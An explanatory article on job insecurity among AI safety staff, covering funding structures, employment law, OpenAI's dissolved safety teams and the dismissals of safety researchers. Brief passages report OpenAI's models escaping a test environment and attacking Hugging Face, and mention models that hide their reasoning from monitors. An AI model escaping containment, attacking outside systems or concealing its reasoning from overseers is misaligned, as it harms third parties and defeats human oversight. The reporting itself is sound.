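# Job security and institutional instability at AI safety employers

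## What it means for an AI safety job to be insecure

AI safety is work on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. It includes researching why AI systems misbehave and how people can control them, testing what the most capable systems can do, and drafting rules for the companies that build them. Job security is the likelihood that workers will keep their jobs on roughly the terms they accepted. Four kinds of organization employ most people in AI safety: companies that build AI systems, nonprofits that live on donations, universities, and government institutes. Since 2020, all four have ended jobs, teams or whole organizations at short notice while the field was growing.

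The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the web forum LessWrong, estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time staff, 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author had estimated about 400 in 2022. These figures are rough, because the author made an intuitive guess for each organization after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and agreed with readers that the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic might be low. By the post's count, 67 active technical organizations shared 604 staff, an average of nine each. In an organization that small, one lost grant or one new director can change everyone's job.

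### Who pays, and who can end the work

| Employer | Source of the money | Usual contract | Who can end the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | Investors and customers | Open-ended; at-will in the US | Executives and managers |
| Nonprofit | Foundations and individual donors | Open-ended, or as long as a grant lasts | The director and board; in practice also a large donor |
| University | Grants, donations, the university's own budget | Often fixed-term | The faculty or department above the group; its funders |
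| Government institute | Taxes | Civil service post, fixed-term contract or secondment | Ministers, agency heads, legislators |

The most important employers here are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their safety staff are few and are paid from the same budget as their product engineers. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A manager can disband a group that small without much disruption to the rest of the business.

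Most US staff of these companies work at will, which means that either side may end the job at any time, for any reason that is not unlawful. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, section 2922 of the labor code applies this rule to any job without a set term (Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2922*, 2024). Every state except Montana presumes that employment is at will, according to Justia's *At-Will Employment & Relevant Legal Implications*, though a contract can limit the grounds for dismissal. The employer may also change the terms of an at-will job without notice, according to the same page, so a company can move a safety researcher to other work without dismissing her.

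Nonprofits depend on donors, so the number to ask about is runway, which is how many months the organization can pay its current costs from money in hand. A nonprofit with $1.2 million in the bank and costs of $100,000 a month has a runway of twelve months. Grants that donors have promised but not yet sent don't count, so an organization with large promised grants can still be weeks from missing payroll. Runway can matter more than the contract. An open-ended job at a nonprofit with four months of money is less secure than a two-year job with the two years' salary already in the account. Some researchers have no employer and live on a personal grant, with no notice period or redundancy pay if the donor stops funding them.

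A university institute often has no legal existence of its own. Its host institution, a university or charity, legally employs its staff, holds its money and approves each hire. A university group therefore needs approval from both a funder and its host. A faculty (the division of the university that the institute belongs to) can wind down an institute by refusing new contracts, even while donors still want to pay for it. Some small nonprofits are hosted by a larger charity in the same way.

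University researchers also tend to work on fixed-term contracts, which end on a set date or when a task is complete unless the employer renews them. *Are profiles of job insecurity associated with health‐related indicators among faculty*, a study of Swedish universities, cites OECD findings that such contracts have become more common across the academic sector. Faculty also worry about the success of grant applications, the split between teaching and research time, and the state of the outside job market, according to *Insecurity and psychological well-being among faculty in academia*.

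British law gives fixed-term staff some protection when their contracts end. Under the UK government's guidance, *Fixed-term employment contracts*, the employer doesn't have to give notice when the end date arrives, but a decision not to renew counts as a dismissal, and after two years' service the employer needs a fair reason for it. That threshold will drop to six months on 1 January 2027, for both fixed-term and permanent staff, according to the government's *Unfair dismissal rights*. After four years on fixed-term contracts, an employee normally becomes permanent. But the example of a fair reason in *Fixed-term employment contracts* is that the employer plans to stop doing the work the contract was for, so the law protects a researcher less when her institute is dropping her subject than when her manager dislikes her.

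Government institutes use several of these arrangements at once. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers decide its purpose. In 2024 it advertised a post at £85,000 to £135,000 as a temporary job, a loan or a secondment, for 12 to 24 months. When the post ends, a person on loan or secondment normally returns to their home employer, while a temporary employee has to find another job. Short-term jobs also exist outside government departments. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a fixed-term defense and security post in August 2026 at £45,505 to £51,241.

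### Four losses under one headline

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024, the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX cut off funding to its grantees in 2022, and the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute and gave it a new purpose in 2025. These events involved quite different losses, and at least four kinds need separate names rather than the single label "safety jobs are disappearing".

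Pay stops when money no longer reaches the person. A role ends when the person can no longer do the job they held, even if the employer offers them another. A team ends when the group stops existing as a unit, which can happen without any dismissals if managers move every member elsewhere. The purpose changes when the employment continues but serves a different end. This is usually called mission drift.

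*A Person-Centered Approach to Job Insecurity* (Nawrocka, De Witte and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes quantitative job insecurity, the worry about losing the job, from qualitative job insecurity, the worry about losing valued features of it, such as its tasks, pay or prospects. The paper notes that a permanent contract may protect a person from the threat of job loss but not from the threat to the job's content. The study surveyed 3,694 Belgian workers in three waves, six months apart. When a worker's worry about losing the job rose above its usual level for that person, their worry about the job's features tended to be higher than usual six months later. The study did not find the reverse. This may not apply to AI safety, since the study measured feelings in a general workforce rather than events in a small field. If it does, staff who are uneasy about where the work is heading will not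 necessarily start to fear for their jobs.

The two worries are also linked to different behavior. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 665 employees of knowledge-intensive firms in coastal China for *Dual dimensions of job insecurity and their associations with proactivity and innovation*. Those who feared losing the job took somewhat less initiative at work (a standardized coefficient of −0.215), and those who feared that its conditions would get worse took more (0.638). Each person answered only once, on a questionnaire handed out by human resources managers, so the study can't show which way the causation runs. The results do suggest that a single question about how secure people feel would combine two worries that have opposite associations with initiative.

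Even the two-way split is too coarse for AI safety, because it puts a smaller bonus, the breakup of a team and a change of purpose into one category. People who took a job to reduce a risk will not feel these as the same kind of loss.

### Four invented cases

Suppose a company moves a researcher from its safety team to a product team at the same salary. Her old colleagues continue their safety work without her.

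A second researcher lives on a one-year personal grant. Four months in, the funder collapses and the payments stop. A month later a nonprofit hires him to finish the same project.

An evaluator at a government institute tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A new director decides to stop publishing the institute's reports and to send them only to the minister and the company that built each model. The evaluator keeps the same desk, title, pay and colleagues.

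Finally, a research institute loses its staff one by one over two years as each leaves for a better job. After the last one leaves, the board closes the institute.

| Person | Pay stops | Role ends | Team ends | Purpose changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher moved to product work | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grantee | For a month | For a month | He had none | No |
| Evaluator | No | No | No | Probably |
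| Staff of the closed institute | No | No, they resigned | Yes, after they left | Depends on the new post |

The institute would get the worst headline of the four even though its staff lost the least, and the evaluator would get no headline.

His row says "probably" because whether the purpose of his job has changed depends on what he thought it was. An outsider with access to the payroll and the organization chart could settle every other entry in the row. If he believed his reports were useful because the public and other governments could read them, most of their value has gone. If he believed they were useful because companies fix faults before release, he may have lost very little, and the director can sincerely say that the institute is doing what it always did. In disputes about mission drift, both sides often agree on what happened but disagree about what the job was for.

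A person's savings, like an organization's runway, can determine whether an interruption in pay ends a role. If the grantee has three months of expenses saved, he has an unpleasant month and then resumes his work, but if he has only two weeks' worth, he may have to take the first job he can find and lose the work as well as the month's pay.

If the company also moves the researcher's colleagues to other work, the safety team has ended without anyone losing their job. The company's statement that it dismissed no one and a former employee's statement that the safety team is gone can then both be true.

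### Why two people can rank the same employers differently

Two people might be choosing between the same two jobs. One mainly needs an income, and the other mainly wants a certain piece of safety research done.

The first job is on a company's safety team. Suppose, for illustration, that the company has a 20% chance each year of dissolving the team, and that it would then find other posts for four out of five members. A member has a 20% yearly chance of losing the work but only a 4% chance of losing the income. The other job is at a nonprofit with, say, a 10% yearly chance of running out of money, in which case everyone would lose both the work and the income. On these figures, the company is the safer employer for someone who needs the income, while the nonprofit is safer for someone who wants the research done.

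How much a person can do while the job lasts also matters. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that staff at these companies may have stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than researchers elsewhere. If so, someone who cares only about the research might reasonably take the job that is more likely to end, because they would get more done in a year there.

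Pay also makes it harder to leave when a job's purpose changes. 80,000 Hours notes that compensation at these companies is high and often rewards people for staying, at least for the first few years, and that some people leave later than they think they should. This gives security to someone who needs the income, but it may keep someone who took the job for its purpose there after that purpose is gone.

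## When a company dissolves a safety team

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI dissolved three teams that outsiders described as safety teams, and each time moved the remaining members to other work. In July 2026 it placed its safety staff under a research executive. A month later the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also broken up a fourth team, which the company denies.

| Team | Task | Staff at the end | Lifespan | What came just before | Where members went |
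| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment | Ways to control AI smarter than people | About 25 | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both leaders left | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on preparing for human-level AI | Unclear | Ended October 2024 | Its leader resigned | Economists to the chief economist, the rest to various teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | 7 | September 2024 to early 2026 | No public resignation | Various teams |
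| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | Unclear | October 2023 to July 2026 (disputed) | Safety and research merged | Subject leads in existing teams |

### Superalignment and its computing power

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to solve alignment for superintelligence (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Alignment means making an AI system do what people intend, and superintelligence means AI much smarter than any human. Current methods rely on people judging a system's output, which they can't do reliably when the system is far better at the task than they are.

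The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, and then to run it on vast amounts of computing power so that it could do much of the remaining research. Other AI systems would help check work that people could not check alone. The researchers would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to see whether their tests caught these models. Without a great deal of computing power, a team with a plan like this can do little more than small experiments.

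In July 2023, OpenAI promised its superalignment effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but set no schedule for providing it. If the company had secured 100 units by then, it had to supply 20 by mid-2027, and it could provide five a year or hold most of them back until the last year. It was also unclear who would receive the compute. OpenAI dedicated it to aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, so the company could arguably count other teams' work toward the 20%. Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, was just as broad that month in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), saying that the 20% would go to the "effort".

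*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work who said the team never got close to that share. One source said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. The team drew on the company's regular compute budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

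OpenAI's refusals are better evidence of a broken promise than the shortfall is, because a company that meant to keep the pledge had little reason to keep rejecting requests from a team so far below its share. The shortfall alone doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The team lasted about ten months, and an even spread over four years would have supplied only about a fifth of the pledged total by then.

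Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back a former employee's vested equity if that person publicly criticized the company. Chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing the paperwork.

The sources disagreed about when the team's problems getting compute began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired Altman and then had to reinstate him after a staff revolt. Sutskever lost his board seat and never returned to work. These sources said he had been the only member of the team with enough standing in the company to win arguments over compute. Another person told Kahn that the team had been short of compute from the start.

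Sutskever and Leike announced their exits in the same week of May 2024. Leike wrote in a series of public posts that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities until he reached a breaking point (CNN, 2024). He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" in recent months and struggling for compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The resignations prompted OpenAI to disband the team and reassign its remaining members, about 25 people.

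Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They wanted more emphasis on testing the models then in development and less on theoretical work on future ones. This changed the job's purpose, as well as its team, for a researcher who had joined to work on superintelligence.

The reassigned staff joined OpenAI's broader research efforts, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024). Later that month, the company set up a Safety and Security Committee of Altman and three other directors and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Morris describes the committee as a new team with the same charge, which is misleading because a board committee that recommends safeguards doesn't do alignment research. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named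 eight more safety researchers who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how well prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI about as capable as a person. On 23 October 2024, its leader, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving after more than six years and that the company was disbanding the team. Quartz reported that the team's economists would move under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members would join various teams.

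According to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Brundage said he left because OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could publish and because he thought people would take warnings about AI more seriously from someone outside the industry. Meyer suggests that his shrinking role may also have contributed. Brundage's job had once covered safety testing methods and the governance of present-day AI, but it narrowed to AGI alone as OpenAI hired senior policy staff with political experience. Losing the economists to Chatterji may have finally prompted him to leave. This is a guess, because Brundage's post did not mention it and he had not replied to Meyer's questions before publication.

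Brundage left on friendlier terms than Leike. OpenAI offered him funding, compute credits and early access to models for his independent work. He hadn't decided whether to accept, since the help might compromise his independence or appear to. He also argued that people should still take jobs at the company if they took their influence on its culture seriously. He later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*.

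Brundage's staff kept their jobs, but some lost the work they had joined to do. A policy researcher who had worked closely with him left OpenAI soon afterwards, telling colleagues that there no longer seemed to be a place for that kind of work at the company.

OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Altman announced the team on 25 September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its leader. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had dissolved it in the preceding weeks and transferred all seven employees. OpenAI attributed the change to routine reorganization. Achiam became chief futurist and had left the company by August. No public dispute or resignation preceded the decision, so a company can dissolve a team even when its leader is not leaving at the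 time.

### The 2026 merger and the dispute over Preparedness

Johannes Heidecke had run OpenAI's safety systems group since 2024. The group worked on how OpenAI's current models behaved and tested them for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, from the technology news site TNW, counted the change as the second such move in under two years. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) described his exit as part of a larger shakeup of OpenAI's leadership.

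This change merged reporting lines. The safety systems group kept its name and immediately got a new head, and its staff could keep doing the same work. But a safety lead who disagreed with research managers about a launch now had to take the matter to an executive responsible for both safety and research.

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, and designed ways to contain the danger. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. The company described the change as streamlining, according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*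 (Dent, 2026).

An OpenAI spokesperson then denied the central claim, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) printed the statement beside the newspaper's account.

These accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. TNW published *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) before its writers had asked OpenAI for comment, and they later admitted they should have asked first. They wrote in their correction that nobody disputed that the work had been divided by subject. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. The remaining disagreement is whether several specialists in different groups under one manager are still a team.

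Whether OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team or reorganized it depends on facts the company has not published. If the specialists share a budget and a work plan, and one person is responsible for the overall assessment of each model, then OpenAI has reorganized the team. If they each plan and report separately, with Jain as their only link, the team no longer exists, even though its work continues. The statement named Jain as the common manager but did not name a head of Preparedness.

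Dylan Scandinaro, who held that post, had joined from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, and about five months later he moved to research on AI systems that improve themselves. TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job in the reorganization, which sets it apart from OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026. Scandinaro stayed at the company and probably kept a good deal of influence, but his case shows that a person who changes companies to lead a particular team can't count on leading it for a year.

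### Why counts of disbanded teams differ

News reports differ on how many safety teams OpenAI has closed. In July 2026, TNW listed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. A month later, it called Preparedness the third closure, leaving out Mission Alignment. The Italian news agency Adnkronos also called Preparedness the third in *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, although the article named all three earlier teams, which would make Preparedness the fourth.

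The total depends on what the counter includes:

| What counts | Teams | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical alignment research only | Superalignment | 1 |
| Any team working on AI risk, if OpenAI accepts that it closed | Superalignment, AGI Readiness | 2 |
| The same, plus the team that promoted the mission | Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment | 3 |
| The same, plus the disputed case | All four | 4 |

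Most of the confusion is about Mission Alignment, partly because of its name. The team promoted OpenAI's purpose, whereas Superalignment developed methods for training and checking AI systems. TNW called Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, which had ended four months before Mission Alignment began. Any continuation of Superalignment's technical work would have taken place in OpenAI's research division, where the company sent the researchers when it dissolved the team.

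A count of four is defensible for studying how often OpenAI reorganizes staff whose jobs relate to its public commitments, but it does not show that the company has abandoned technical safety research four times. None of the totals includes the July 2026 merger, which may have affected more safety staff than the end of a seven-person team.

### Spreading safety staff out or keeping them together

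Chen defended the merger by arguing that safety staff should be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. A separate team may see a model only when it is nearly finished, when changes are hard to make and the launch date is close. A safety researcher who works with the people training the model can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix.

After OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, several safety specialists outside the company told The Information that keeping the team apart from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because separation can set groups against each other. TNW adds that nobody may act on a central team's warnings, since the people writing the assessments are not the ones closest to the models. It says many companies have moved their computer security staff into engineering teams for this reason.

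The argument for a separate team is mainly about power. The team's leader can object to a launch without first persuading the manager responsible for it. If the team also has its own budget, product managers can't take its staff or compute whenever they are behind schedule. Outsiders can also see who leads a separate team, what the company promised it and when it ends. TNW reports that critics of the July merger make part of this argument, saying that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product.

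Superalignment is a poor test of the argument about budgets because the team never had its own budget. It had two senior leaders and a public promise, but executives outside the team decided each quarter how much compute it got. Its failure suggests that a public pledge is a weak substitute for control over resources, but doesn't show that a safety team with guaranteed resources would do badly.

Sutskever's ability to object helped the Superalignment team only while he had influence. Once he lost it, the team had nobody of equal standing to argue for compute, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days of both leaders leaving. AGI Readiness also ended when its leader left. A separate safety team can therefore depend heavily on one or two people. OpenAI replaced Heidecke immediately in 2026, and it could have appointed new heads for Superalignment and AGI Readiness too.

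A separate team's greatest advantage was that it left a visible record. Journalists could ask what had happened to Superalignment's compute because there was a named team, a percentage and a date. Safety researchers scattered across a research division rarely leave anything so easy to check, and their managers can move them to product work one at a time without outsiders noticing.

The refused requests for compute fit the warning that separation creates rival camps, but they may simply reflect scarce chips and a policy of putting products first. If so, moving the researchers to other teams would not have solved the problem, because their new managers would have faced the same pressure. Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, according to Meyer. Many had probably decided to leave before the reorganization, so the departures are only weak evidence against integration.

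The record of launches and accidents doesn't show that either arrangement works better. OpenAI gave staff only nine days to test the safety of its GPT-4o model in 2024, sources told Fortune, when Preparedness was a separate team. The team was still separate in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In early August, after the reported breakup, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of concern about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Someone in the company could still slow a project, but OpenAI has not said who made the decision, as TNW notes, and the old team may have done the tests behind it.

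These cases suggest that the organization chart matters less than who allocates compute and whether an influential executive will support the safety staff. A separate team with neither control over compute nor such an executive's support is easy to deprive of resources and then close. Spreading its members across other teams makes a public closure less likely, but gives each member less protection against a gradual change of duties. That arrangement is probably better for someone who mainly wants a steady income, though someone who wants to do one particular kind of safety research has reason to worry about both arrangements.

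### Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind

Staff elsewhere have lost their jobs along with their team. Twitter cut about half its workforce in November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company, including nearly everyone on its machine learning ethics team. The team had studied harms such as racial bias in Twitter's own algorithms. The new owner's cost cutting ended the team, and its members had no other safety group in the company to join.

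Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere and left about seven, whom Microsoft laid off in early 2023 during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The case counts against the claim that working closely with product staff makes safety jobs more secure. The team had helped designers apply Microsoft's principles to particular products, yet Microsoft closed it and kept the central Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules.

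Meta's decision in November 2023 looked more like OpenAI's. The company split up its Responsible AI team, moving most members to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would bring them closer to the development of its technology and that it remained committed to safe AI. Like the teams at Twitter and Microsoft, this one worked mostly on fairness and other present-day harms, so its end is little evidence of how Meta would treat researchers who study catastrophic risks.

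Safety teams also grew at some companies in the same period. Members of Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. These figures don't show how long any one project or subgroup lasted. Anthropic also hired Leike and Schulman from OpenAI in 2024. Leike resumed his alignment research there within weeks of resigning, though a less prominent researcher might have waited much longer for a comparable job.

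## When individual safety staff are dismissed

When OpenAI dissolved its safety teams, it moved the remaining members to other work and kept paying them. A dismissed employee loses both the work and the pay on the same day, though the team usually continues its work. In the best-known cases, the company has accused the person of breaking a rule and the person has suspected the company of getting rid of a critic, and outsiders rarely have enough information to tell which account is right.

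### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak and Balesni worked on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which can reveal misbehavior. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, when METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

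The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. Its security staff called in several employees and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on the messaging app Signal. Some of the researchers had set those messages to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

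Greenblatt dealt with OpenAI's staff on more than one matter that summer. He had drafted a proposal asking AI companies not to build models that hide their reasoning. Balesni says he sent Greenblatt a similar proposal, with company secrets removed, after OpenAI authorized him to discuss it. METR had also contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. An investigator who knew only that someone had chatted with Greenblatt therefore couldn't tell whether the chat was part of that person's job or a leak. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and all three researchers deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to an outsider.

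The three say OpenAI gave them different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express (2026). Balesni wrote that the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it immediately. Headlines that blame all three dismissals on Signal chats therefore don't match Wang's account.

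OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to in her case.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They argued that if OpenAI now dismissed people for conduct it had treated as normal a month earlier, everyone there would have to guess what was allowed. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also said they had talked to board members and top executives about their outside contacts. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent assessors work inside the company.

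OpenAI replied the next day that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter. It denied that the decisions were related to raising concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, the company referred later that month to a "pattern of misconduct", again without details.

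Both sides accept that OpenAI dismissed the three after an investigation and that Signal played some part in it. They disagree about whether the researchers mishandled sensitive information and about OpenAI's motive. Outsiders cannot read the deleted messages, the investigators' findings or the permission that Balesni says he had. It would also help a lot to know whether other employees used Signal the same way and kept their jobs.

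The researchers' opinions alone probably didn't cost them their jobs. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition asking for AI development to slow down. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The researchers suspect they were fired over more specific objections. They had argued inside the company against model designs that are hard to monitor, and Korbak had complained that METR would get too little access. OpenAI's policy of keeping personnel matters private explains why it has told the public so little. The researchers say it gave them no written explanation either, which the policy doesn't explain.

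A less sinister possibility is that OpenAI sincerely but wrongly believed the three had betrayed it. Balesni said part of him hoped the cause was a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people after a difficult summer.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI could decline to answer because the letter was not a subpoena.

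California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. According to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found. The suit might make internal records public, but it isn't an employment case, and a ruling is unlikely to settle why OpenAI dismissed the three.

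### Aschenbrenner and Gebru

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, a former member. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it was unclear what information OpenAI accused them of leaking.

That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He had also given board members a memo criticizing OpenAI's defenses against foreign spies. He said the company told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

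Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they sent outsiders a cleaned-up document and that OpenAI treated their outside contacts as a betrayal. The company may be using its confidentiality rules against critics. But safety researchers depend on colleagues at other organizations far more than most employees do, so they would run into these rules more often even if OpenAI applied them evenly.

Timnit Gebru and Google disagree about whether she was dismissed. Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied harms such as bias. In late 2020, Google told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google couldn't meet them. Google answered that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and criticized an email she had sent to an internal group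 for women and their allies. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had fallen short of the company's standards and that Gebru had resigned. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

Much of that correspondence became public, so outsiders can judge this case better than OpenAI's. Gebru's offer to discuss a leaving date was not obviously a resignation, and Google chose to end her employment at once. Google's position on the paper itself was easier to defend, since companies do review their employees' research before publication. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

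### Meta and the Virtue AI team

In June 2026, Meta hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a startup that made tools for testing AI systems and blocking their dangerous behavior. Meta did not buy the company, and it let the new hires go about four months later.

Two of the founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The third, Sanmi Koyejo, was to report to Rob Fergus, who headed a separate research lab, according to People Matters. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, blamed clashing work styles, said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" and added that Meta remained committed to AI safety. The reports don't include the founders' account, so outsiders can't tell whether "work styles" refers to a disagreement about safety, a management problem or something else.

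This case had no leak inquiry or public accusation of misconduct, but it shows a risk of being hired as part of a group. A junior engineer at Virtue AI might have got on well with everyone at Meta and still lost the job because the founders' arrangement had failed. The founders are prominent academics, so they probably had more places to go than their staff did. Somebody who joins a frontier lab as part of a package has reason to ask whether they would keep the job if the people who negotiated it left.

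### What California law allows

Employment in California is usually at will, so a court there could consider whether OpenAI had an unlawful reason for dismissing its three researchers, such as discrimination or retaliation, but would not normally consider whether the company was right about them. An employer can lawfully dismiss someone because of a clash of work styles or an honest mistake about that person.

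Retaliation means punishing someone for an act that the law protects. Section 1102.5 of California's labor code protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law, even if she is wrong. The report can go to a government body, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the violation. If the employer punishes her within 90 days, the law presumes retaliation until the employer offers a legitimate reason. If she then shows that the report contributed to the decision, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway.

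SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, covers reports of some dangers that may not involve breaking any other law. Its whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026 and protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes most alignment researchers at a frontier lab, but not its sales staff or outside contractors. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

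To be protected, the employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

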